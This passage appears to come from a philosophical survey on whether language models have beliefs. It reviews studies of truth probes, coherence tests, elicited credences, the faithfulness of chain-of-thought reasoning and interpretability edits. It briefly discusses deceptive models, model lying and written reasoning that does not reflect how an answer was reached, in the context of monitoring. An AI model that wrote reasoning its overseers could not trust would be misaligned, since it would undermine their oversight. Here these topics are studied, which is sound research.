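In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network as a probe, using labelled sentences, and it classified sentences impressively well. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the dataset had sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on the layer and the training method. This happened even when they had trained the probe on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' method also performed poorly on negated sentences.

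This result is hard to read as evidence about what the model believed, because it would be very strange for a model to take "Penguins can fly" to be false but have no view about "Penguins cannot fly". More likely, the probe had learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences, such as whether the words normally occur together.

Also in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found linear truth directions that carried over from one topic to another. One of their methods sets w to the average activation for true sentences minus the average for false ones, so it needs hardly any training. They also edited activations along the direction and checked whether this changed the model's answers about whether a statement was true. But in some cases the direction for ordinary sentences about cities differed from the direction for negated ones. One explanation they considered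 was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having a single feature for truth.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

Economists can find out someone's credences by paying her according to her Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this won't work for a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and edit every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for an internal state that a probe has picked out:

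- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and probability, works for combinations of sentences, and stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: one method of reading it works for every subject, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

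A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy is included because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models do so well. A state would fail the coherence standard if the probe gave different readings for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity is the most practical of the four standards. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but a researcher would then need a new probe for every subject and couldn't use any of them on subjects where she didn't already know the answers.

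Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a model advising someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end and it then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was relying on that state. But a belief's effect on what a model writes generally depends on other things too, such as its goals. For example, a deceptive model and an honest one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things.

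They drop Harding's separate requirement that a state be able to misrepresent, since anything that marks sentences as true or false could mark one wrongly. They also allow that no state in a language model might meet the four standards, and think that saying the model has beliefs wouldn't be very useful in that case.

### Can an accurate probe reveal a false belief?

Choosing a probe for its accuracy could hide the model's mistakes, which the probe is meant to find. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 sentences. A probe that perfectly recorded what the model took to be true would match the labels 90 per cent of the time. If another probe matched them 95 per cent of the time, a researcher would choose that one, although it was a worse guide to what the model took to be true. Training a probe on the labels makes this worse, because it penalises the probe each time it correctly picks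 up one of the model's mistakes.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose starting with sentences that the model almost certainly has right. They compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where one starts with whether there are chairs in the room and leaves monetary policy for later. Once a probe works on the easy sentences, researchers can apply it to subjects that the model may be wrong about.

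This is sensible, but it depends on uniformity and doesn't distinguish the three possible readings. On the easy sentences, what is true, what the model takes to be true and what people say will nearly always agree, so the probe will do well whichever of these it has learned. Evidence that the model uses what the probe detects helps more. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer, the probe gives the wrong claim a high score, and editing the activation along the probe's direction corrects the answer. Then there is a good case that the researchers have found a false quasi-belief.

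Another approach is to give a model false beliefs on purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein note that whoever controls a model's training data could deceive it like Descartes's demon. In that case they would consider judging its beliefs by reasonableness instead of accuracy, because the model might have drawn sensible conclusions from bad evidence. *When role playing do models believe what they say* describes an experiment of this kind with fifteen personas. It compares statements that a persona would endorse with statements that are true by present-day standards, using probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data. The experimenters induced the personas in four ways, from light to heavy, mainly in a model with 70 billion weights. They report "a spectrum of internalization" across the methods that trained the model further. Present-day truth was the same throughout, so any change in the probes' readings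 must come from something else they detect.

### A study that applied all four

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards. They trained linear probes on two kinds of activation: the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its results) and the output of single attention heads (which move information from earlier words to later ones).

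Their results are more favourable than the earlier failures suggest. Large models separated true sentences from false ones well, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially good for single attention heads.

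A probe trained on statements about cities that also works on chemistry shows that the model treats the two subjects alike. A probe trained on both subjects is weaker evidence of uniformity, because training may have found a compromise between two separate directions. But a compromise that works on many subjects is still useful for monitoring a model, and Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for uniformity were partly practical.

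Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories, including a minimal functionalism, which roughly holds that a state's causes and effects are what matter. That conclusion seems fair for these theories, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks content comes from conscious experience, since none of the four standards tests for conscious experience.

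### Could the wording explain the score?

A probe's score means little unless we know how well something simpler would do. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, compares several published probes with classifiers that see only the text. For the truth probes, these classifiers count short sequences of letters and words in each sentence, with no access to the model. Their accuracy is the floor, and Garg measures how much of the distance from the floor to the ceiling a probe covers:

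U = (probe's score − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

The floor was between 0.97 and 0.99 for two of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, which compare the sizes of numbers. A sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true if the other number is also below a hundred, so a classifier can do well by learning which numbers tend to come first in true sentences. A probe's score of 0.99 on these sentences is therefore hardly evidence of anything inside the model.

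Transfer from one dataset to another is much better evidence. When Garg trained the text classifier on the number sentences and tested it on translations from Spanish, it scored 0.49, which is chance. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer. With a ceiling of 1, U is (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.94. When the training data was ordinary and negated sentences about cities and the test data was negated translations, the text classifier scored 0.50 and the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.99.

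These results make it very unlikely that the probes only detect wording. They also make it less likely that the probes detect what people commonly say. Hardly anybody writes that a certain Spanish word does *not* mean "floor", whether or not that's true, so frequency can't separate the true sentences from the false ones. A feature that detects words that normally go together would class the true sentences as false and the false ones as true. Garg acknowledges that the results don't show whether the model uses what the probes detect.

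Garg also examined the network trained on Othello games. A classifier based on who had placed each disc, without accounting for the rule that trapped discs change colour, scored 0.81 at distinguishing "mine", "yours" and "empty" squares. The linear probe scored 0.99, so the activations must carry information about which discs have changed colour.

### Layers, lists and sums

Poulis and colleagues asked how far a single truth direction reaches. They trained probes at every layer of four models with between about 2 and 9 billion weights, and used nine tasks of varying difficulty. These are some of the tasks, with the layers at which probes trained on the same task began to do well in their main model:

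| Task | Example | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle |
| One fact with "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle |
| Counting in a list of five | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | Late |
| One operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | Late |

In the main model, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, however, it gave high readings to false negated sentences and low readings to true ones, so it scored close to 0 on them, whereas guessing would have scored about 0.5. We would expect this if the early layers represent whether a city and a country belong together but don't yet represent the effect of the word "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe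 worked on both plain and negated sentences.

The early direction is therefore a mislabelled feature, and there is no evidence that the model first believes that Paris is in Australia and then revises that belief a few layers later. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the variation connected with truth lay along a direction that reverses for negated sentences, and how much lay along one that doesn't. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.1 at layer 7, and both were about 0.33 at layer 12. In later layers, the direction that ignores negation had the larger share. An earlier study by Lennart Bürger and colleagues examined only layer 12 and concluded that models represent truth in two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues attribute that result to layer 12 being midway through the shift from one direction to the other.

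Adding the instruction "Is the following correct?" before a sentence about cities produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the one found without it. Some probes also transferred better with an instruction. Those trained on sums with two operations had worked poorly on sentences about cities, but now averaged 0.96. Asking a model whether Paris is in France seems to change where the network keeps the relevant information, or to make the network work out a verdict it otherwise wouldn't need, presumably without changing where the model places Paris.

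Probes failed in another way on harder tasks. On new five-city lists, a probe trained on lists of that length scored 0.82, while one trained on two-city lists scored 0.57. The two-city task has a shortcut, because "exactly two" of two cities means both. Performance began to fall at lists of three. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

These results may mean that the models had no belief about the sentences. Someone who reads "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" needn't have an opinion about whether it's true until she does the sum, and a model that is only processing the sentence may not do the sum either. Poulis and colleagues didn't examine what the models answered, so they can't tell whether the probes failed on sums the models could do. They tested only linear probes at the last position, and their longer sentences were also harder. They caution that larger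 models, or ones trained to reason at length, might behave differently.

### A conversation that reverses the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested what happens to a probe's readings as a conversation goes on. Their main model was Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights. They gave it yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, recorded the activations at the answer, and trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from the others. If φ is the probe's total before σ turns it into a probability, then

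margin = the sum over all questions of φ(factual answer) − φ(other answer)

The margin is positive when the probe's readings are higher overall for factual answers than for wrong ones, and negative when they are lower.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. They added two examples, including one in which the Earth was larger than the sun. The proportion of factual answers to general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, and the margin became negative. The model had only followed an instruction, so the probe may have been detecting which answer was the right one to give. To rule this out, the researchers trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, labelling the factual answers as factual in both.

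They then replayed conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether it was conscious. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras, which some religious traditions describe as centres of energy in the body, and ended by calling itself a god. The new probe's readings for general questions hardly changed, but its readings for questions on the topic of the conversation reversed. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

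| Questions | Factual answers before | Factual answers after |
|---|---|---|
| General, with the conversation about consciousness | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| About consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| About chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The conversation about chakras is a clearer case than the one about machine consciousness, because philosophers disagree about what would make a machine conscious. The reversal occurred at every layer from about a third of the way through the model, so probing a different layer wouldn't have avoided it. The 12-billion-weight version changed somewhat less, and the 4-billion-weight version hardly changed at all. Burns and colleagues' consistency method usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation, and was sometimes unreliable even on general questions.

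Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its mind. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. An actor reading both parts of a play would switch in the same way, but it would be very odd for someone's beliefs to reverse every time it was her turn to speak. A conversation produced by another model shifted the readings about as well as one that Gemma took part in. But when the conversation contained a science fiction story about people living inside the sun, the readings for questions about the story barely moved.

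But an actor playing a murderer still believes that he hasn't killed anyone. To show that the model is like the actor, researchers would need to find a state that keeps marking the claims about chakras as false while the model makes them. The "factuality" direction isn't that state, because it follows the role. So the feature also seems mislabelled, and a better label might be "what the current speaker would accept". Training on opposite-day questions didn't stop the direction from following the role, perhaps because someone playing opposite day changes what she says but not what she thinks.

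Evidence that models use such a direction is also limited. Lampinen and colleagues measured activations after the answer was in place, so they couldn't show that the direction helped produce it. In separate experiments, they edited activations before the answer, and the same edit sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

Work on stories about other people's beliefs suggests how a model could confuse a speaker's view with the facts. If a story says that Anna believes a red cup is blue, capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, find that the model holds both colours in the same kind of slot and that a separate routing mechanism selects the one the question calls for. They took the part of the activation that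 carried Anna's colour and put it where the model reads the real one, or did the reverse. In three models, this moved the result 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the substituted colour, against a baseline of 3 per cent.

Nobody has shown that models handle truth the way they handle colours in a short story, which are much simpler than views about chakras. If they do, a probe that reads only the slot could detect that something is marked as true, but not who it is marked as true for. Engineers who wanted to catch a model writing what it takes to be false would also have to read the routing.

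## Tests of consistency and reasoning in language models

Researchers can test whether a language model's answers are consistent without looking inside it. If the model answers "yes" both when asked whether Paris is in France and when asked whether Paris is outside France, at least one answer is false. A person who believed both would be making a mistake. Whether the model has made one is a separate question, because something can contain contradictory statements without being irrational, as a drawer of old newspapers can.

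### Do coherence norms apply to a model?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish irrational things from arational ones. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because she falls short of a standard that applies to her. A toaster is arational, because no such standard applies to it. They grant for the sake of argument that models have internal states that represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. They argue that none are if the model has only learned to predict text:

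1. A belief is defective if it is false, whatever else it is good for.
2. In a model that has only learned to predict text, a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse.
3. A false state can make the predictions better, for example if a simplified picture of the world fits the text more closely than an accurate one.
4. So no state of such a model is a belief.

The same reasoning implies that language models need not be coherent. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts, so contradictory beliefs can't all be true. But a language model learns from text in which people constantly contradict one another, and if it represents that text accurately, it will sometimes support both sides.

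Further training can change this. If human raters reward true answers, the model's states acquire the function of being accurate as well as that of predicting words. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera, or training text chosen because it is true, could have the same effect. States whose function is to be accurate can be beliefs. Consistency is a standard for beliefs because inconsistent beliefs can't all be true. Probabilistic coherence is also a standard because, for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

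The line between the two sorts of model is probably less sharp than this. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a purely predictive model's picture of the world is only a means of predicting text, so it is not a defect if the picture is false. But if the function of human beliefs comes from evolution, they too are only a means, in their case of surviving and having children. If truth can still be the standard for human beliefs, it is hard to see why it couldn't also be the standard for the states of a network whose goal is to predict text.

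*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tests whether models that accept A, and accept that if A then B, also accept B. Among models from the French company Mistral, those further trained to follow instructions did about as well as those without that training. The result gives no sign that further training is what makes models coherent. It doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues, though, because they ask which models the standard of coherence applies to, not which models meet it. Training a model to follow instructions is also different from training it to be truthful.

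Failures are also hard to interpret. A model trained for truthfulness may contradict itself because its beliefs are inconsistent or because it is accurately modeling contradictory text. Researchers would have to control the consistency of the training text to tell which explanation is right. In companion work led by Peter Hase, the same group trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose inconsistency could be measured. The model's probabilities followed the inconsistency of the text, but when the researchers tried to update the model's beliefs, the results fell far short of what the laws of probability require.

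### Credence from the next word

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, whereas a credence is about a proposition. Hofweber and colleagues get from one to the other by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and looking at how likely it is to agree:

cr(p) = as(p)/(as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure", and ds(p) is the total for those that dissent. Suppose that after a question about Canberra a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "indeed" 0.1 and "no" 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to replies that do neither, such as refusals to discuss the subject. The model's credence is then 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. Without dividing by 0.75, it would be 0.6, and a model that had learned to avoid a subject would seem to doubt every claim about it.

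The formula doesn't force a model's credences in *p* and not-*p* to add up to 1, so researchers can use it to test whether they do. It leaves out replies like "I am certain that *p*" because whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence is worth testing separately. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't work for a model that can lie.

Even for an honest model, readiness to say "yes" is different from strength of belief. A woman with a credence of 0.6 in rain might answer "yes" whenever she had to choose between "yes" and "no", and the formula would give her a credence of 1. A model that has only learned to predict text might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 because six in ten people would say it. Researchers can check such a number by asking the question in another form and seeing whether the model's response fits it.

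### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a check of this kind on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. The medical cases were patient profiles, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second domain used transcripts from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The third used descriptions of social science experiments, and the model had to judge which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

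For each case they asked sixteen questions. Three were about probability: one asked for a number, one for a range, and one for a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these came in matched sets, which put the same choice in different words:

| Wording | An example with a threshold of 20 per cent |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent |
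| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point otherwise |
| Costs | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

Someone with a credence of *p* should expect the bet to earn 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points, which is positive when *p* is above 0.2. So anyone who only wants the most points should accept the bet exactly when she should screen under the other two wordings.

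The hypothesis is that a model has one degree of belief, z, about each patient, and that all sixteen answers depend on it. For each decision,

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x))

Each question has its own α and β. Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The model's threshold for a question is the value of z at which the probability of "yes" is one half, which occurs when logit(z) is −α/β. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, the threshold is 0.2, and the model answers "yes" about 75 per cent of the time when z is 0.3 and about 16 per cent of the time when z is 0.1. With a much larger β and the same threshold, it would nearly always answer "yes" when z is 0.3 and hardly ever when z is 0.1.

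They estimated α and β from one set of cases. For each new case, they worked out z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. In the main test, they predicted the thirteen decisions from the three answers about probability, and then did the reverse. Their main score is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing would score about 0.5.

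| Question | Strongest models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| How well does z predict the other answers? | Scores of 0.8 to 0.95 | Much lower scores |
| Does this carry over to a new wording or domain? | Yes, with scores close to 1 for decisions | Only with a clear loss of accuracy |
| How much of the prediction can one stated probability provide? | Over 90 per cent | Considerably less |
| Does the wording change the threshold? | Hardly | Yes, often with a higher threshold for bets |

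More capable models generally performed better. The strongest, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to applying a fixed threshold to z. Weaker ones, such as the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, answered "yes" more often as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy. Neither giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one nor allowing more complicated curves improved the predictions for any model.

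Smolin and Wilder left out cases in which a model didn't answer all sixteen questions in the required format. This made almost no difference for GPT-5.6 Terra, but it removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta. The results also don't measure accuracy, so a model could be wrong about every patient and still score well if it was wrong in the same way each time.

### Sixteen answers and no vehicle

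According to interpretationism, having beliefs means being predictable as someone who has them. On that view, these results are good evidence that the strongest models have degrees of belief about kidney disease. They also help with the problem that charitable interpretation makes consistency hard to measure. Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number underlies a model's answers, but that assumption could have led to bad predictions, and for weaker models it did.

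Someone who thinks that a belief needs an inner vehicle will want more evidence. The sixteen answers came from separate prompts, each of which repeated the patient's whole profile and asked for reasoning before the answer. The model may therefore have worked out the risk afresh each time from the patient's age and medical history, just as a calculator gives 52 for 37 + 15 without having stored the sum. In that case, z describes what a model tends to conclude about a patient, but nothing in the network represents z before a run begins.

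This needn't mean that models lack beliefs. A doctor who has never met the patient also works out the risk only when someone asks. But once she had made her estimate, we would expect something in her head to carry it. The corresponding test for a model would be to look for an activation in each run that rises and falls with z, and check whether editing it changes the decision. Without such a test, a giant table of answers like Ned Block's could pass. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They see their method as a way to specify the behaviour, and think other researchers should look for the mechanism behind it.

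### Stated probabilities and decisions

Other studies have found conflicts between models' statements and their choices. In 2025 Arka Pal and colleagues reported that models' stated confidence didn't match the bets they made. If a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance but turns down a bet on it that pays two to one, the model may seem to have no real view about the event.

That conclusion may be too quick. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weak model may have a degree of belief that affects all its answers, but have trouble turning it into a number or applying the threshold in its instructions. Someone who dislikes gambling might also refuse the bet while sincerely thinking that the event is likely. But if we can choose a new threshold for each question, we can explain away almost any conflict. We can guard against this by predicting answers to a wording not used to fit the model, and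 the weaker language models did noticeably worse on that test.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter test, which assumes nothing about a model's preferences. Wilder is a co-author, so this work is not wholly independent. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in some of them and not in others. If the model has no information about their risk beyond that 30 per cent, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to have the disease than the rest. If they are more likely to have it, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

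The researchers gave four medical tasks to GPT-5 with low and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all sixteen combinations of task and model, the decision carried information about who was ill that the stated probability did not. For Llama 4 Scout, knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15 per cent on average. For the others the average reduction was 5 or 6 per cent, and for two of them the true reduction might have been zero. The better models' stated probabilities were therefore fairly good, though imperfect, summaries of their information about who was ill.

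Actions should also change in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. In six others they may not have changed at every step, and Llama's decisions about feverish children sometimes changed in the wrong direction.

Yamin and colleagues then tested whether the probabilities fitted one another. Suppose a model thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient has high blood sugar. It puts the chance of diabetes at 80 per cent if she has it and 10 per cent if she doesn't. Its overall figure for diabetes should then be

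0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

If the model gives 30 per cent instead, its credences are incoherent. Models usually missed the required figure by much more than a simple statistical program did, and the models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities weren't reliably closer. So even if a model acts consistently on its estimate for a single z, such as diabetes, that estimate may not fit its others.

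### When the conversation changes the answer

Asking the same question repeatedly is a popular way to measure a model's confidence. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a model may give the same right answer every time, yet quickly abandon it after mild interference from the surrounding text. A measure based on related questions worked better. If a model really takes Canberra to be Australia's capital, for instance, it should also know where Australia's parliament meets. Correct answers tended to survive interference better when the model also got related questions right.

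This fits the idea that a belief is connected with others, whereas a memorised reply need not be. But a more resistant answer isn't always better. Someone who learns from a reliable newspaper that a country has moved its capital ought to change her mind. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, start from the premise that some new information should change a model's beliefs and some shouldn't. In 2024 Hofweber and colleagues thought that norms for changing one's mind didn't yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a model. That view is harder to defend now that models consult documents and use tools during a task.

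A conversation can also test for an unstated commitment. In a guessing game, a player silently picks an object and has to answer every question about that same object. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, study whether models keep to an unstated goal over many turns, and say that current models often lack the stable internal representations they would need. A model can give consistent answers without having picked an object, by making each answer fit the earlier ones. An observer who sees only the answers may be unable to tell whether the model picked one.

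### The streets of Manhattan

In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for a larger kind of incoherence in networks they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always chose a legal next turn and could usually find a route between two junctions, which might suggest that they had learned a map of the city.

If a network navigates by a map, two routes that end at the same junction should leave it with the same options for reaching a given destination, and routes that end at different junctions should normally leave it with different options. The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted a network's directions, the map contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. The errors hardly mattered on normal journeys, but a few forced detours reduced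 one network's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds.

The network may have an inaccurate map, or it may have no map at all. The researchers drew their map by assuming that a single one lay behind all the directions. If the network instead has thousands of habits that each work on some routes, an illegal turn is still a failure, but the network need not contain any state that misrepresents where the streets are. David Lewis's conflicting beliefs about Princeton fall between these two cases, because he had more than one picture of the town and each was coherent.

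A network trained on randomly generated Othello games did well on the same tests, and networks trained on random journeys formed better maps than those trained on efficient ones, presumably because random journeys cover more of the city. In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. These were fairly small networks that had learned a single task, so the results don't show that a large language model's knowledge of New York is equally disjointed. But very good predictions are weak evidence of one coherent representation unless the tests include situations in which a collection of habits would give wrong answers.

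### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models in this "thinking" mode satisfy the axioms of rational choice more often than models that answer directly. A chain of thought looks like a sequence of premises and conclusions. Even when the steps have the right contents in the right order, they amount to inference only if the earlier steps produce the later ones.

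Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to find out when a model settles on its answer. They studied two large models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on multiple-choice questions. One set of questions covered 57 subjects and mostly required recall. The other consisted of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics at graduate level. At each point in a chain of thought they compared

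- a probe trained to predict the model's final answer from its activations so far,
- the answer the model gave when they cut its reasoning short and made it choose, and
- the judgement of another language model, which read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the first model had reached.

On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answer usually predicted the final choice from the start, long before it was clear from the text. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90 per cent throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On the harder questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together as the reasoning went on.

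They measured the difference as the probe's rate of improvement minus that of the reader of the text. For R1 the average gap was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text was a less faithful guide than R1's. Smaller models in the R1 family showed less performative reasoning on the easier questions, apparently because they had to work out more of the answers.

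Being able to predict a model's answer early doesn't prove that the model has already reached it. Someone who knows a friend well may predict how she will vote before the friend has thought about it. The forced answers are better evidence because the model itself produces them, but a person can also guess correctly and only later reach a conclusion. For the easier questions, the simplest explanation is still that the model retrieves the answer and then writes a discussion of it. In that case, its reasoning is like a proof that a student writes after looking up the result. We can judge whether each line follows from the ones before, but the student didn't use those lines to get the answer.

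Remarks such as "wait" are more informative than they may seem. In 215 of 522 responses to the easier questions, the probe's confidence in R1's answer started at 90 per cent or above and never fell below it. R1 changed direction in about 2 per cent of the steps in these responses and 4.5 per cent of the steps in the others. In one response, R1's reasoning first favoured an answer that was right for an old version of the programming language Python, then identified the question as being about a newer version. The text and the probe's reading changed at about the same time.

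If the written remark caused the change, it should come first. For R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's reading, as though the remark described a change that had already happened. For GPT-OSS, the remark tended to come first. Both patterns depended heavily on the definition of a shift, and Boppana and colleagues draw no general conclusion about the order.

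### Whether the text makes a difference

Another part of Smolin and Wilder's study gives better evidence about causes. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of thirty cases in each domain, without asking for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. For any one case, the groups of five answers differed only in the reasoning that came before them. About half the variation in a model's answers to a case was between these groups, so the written reasoning must have affected the answers.

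Written reasoning might help a model only by giving it more time to compute. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave their model as many extra tokens but no content, and its answers didn't improve. So the words probably matter for what they convey, which makes their effect closer to inference than to the blow on the head that makes a man think the streets are wet. The result isn't decisive, because a model might lower its estimate in response to a word like "unlikely" without responding to the reasons around it. A further test would change one premise, keep the rest of the wording the same, and check whether the conclusion changes as logic requires.

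*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) examines whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. If a model accepts something at one step and drops it without saying so by the next, the text can't be a reliable record of its reasoning. Most tests of this kind use questions with one right answer, so a model's ignorance can look like inconsistency. Tsujimura and colleagues instead wrote questions on which any option is correct, and checked whether the model's later answers fit the option it chose.

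Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the same models made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues call this seemingly contradictory. It makes more sense if we judge a model's commitments separately from its reasoning steps. A model can keep its premises stable while taking invalid steps, just as a bookkeeper can stick to the figures she started with and still add them up wrongly. The reverse can also happen, as when a bookkeeper adds correctly but forgets which figures she was using.

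### Steps that nobody wrote down

Models can also go through intermediate steps that never appear in the text. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin" straight away. Inside the network, the researchers found a group of features that represented Texas, which the prompt did not name, and that led to "Austin" together with features for capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

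The edit shows that the hidden step affects the answer in the way its apparent content would lead us to expect. In that respect, it is better evidence of a sequence of contentful states than most written reasoning is. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the one through Texas, so even here the answer doesn't depend on the intermediate step alone.

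It is harder to say whether the model *inferred* that the capital was Austin. It might have drawn that conclusion from the information that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. It might instead have associated the concepts of Texas and a capital with Austin, as people associate salt with pepper. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test for people suggests one for models. If a prompt says that Texas has just moved its capital to Houston, a model that infers should switch to "Houston" at once, while a mere association between Texas and Austin should persist.

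Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with conflicts of this kind in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. The researchers might tell a model that, according to an encyclopedia or an anonymous Reddit post, the capital of France is New York, and then ask it what the capital is. The model reasons in writing before it answers. To find out which city dominates its activations, the researchers copied each activation into a separate run of the model, replacing the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the model went on to mention Paris or New York.

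The balance between the two candidate answers shifted with the instructions and the supposed source of the claim, and it predicted the final answer. Strengthening one candidate inside the network changed the answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the task. These internal states therefore help to cause the model's output, which is one of the conditions for inference. But a state that activates the word "Paris" is not yet a belief that Paris is the capital. The model's written reasoning also discusses both cities, so some of the activations may only reflect which city it has just mentioned.

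### The reason a model gives

Boghossian thinks that a person who infers something takes her premises to support it. If a model takes certain considerations to support its choice, one might expect it to be able to name them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this with pairs of options that differed on four attributes. For example, two drugs might each have low, medium or high scores for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four. The model had to choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most.

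They used a model's choices in 400 such problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, and predicted its choices in 100 new ones. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two options on that attribute. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and drug A is two levels better, efficacy contributes 3 points for A. If safety has a weight of 1 and drug B is one level better, safety contributes 1 point for B. Efficacy is the estimated driver of this choice because it contributes more points.

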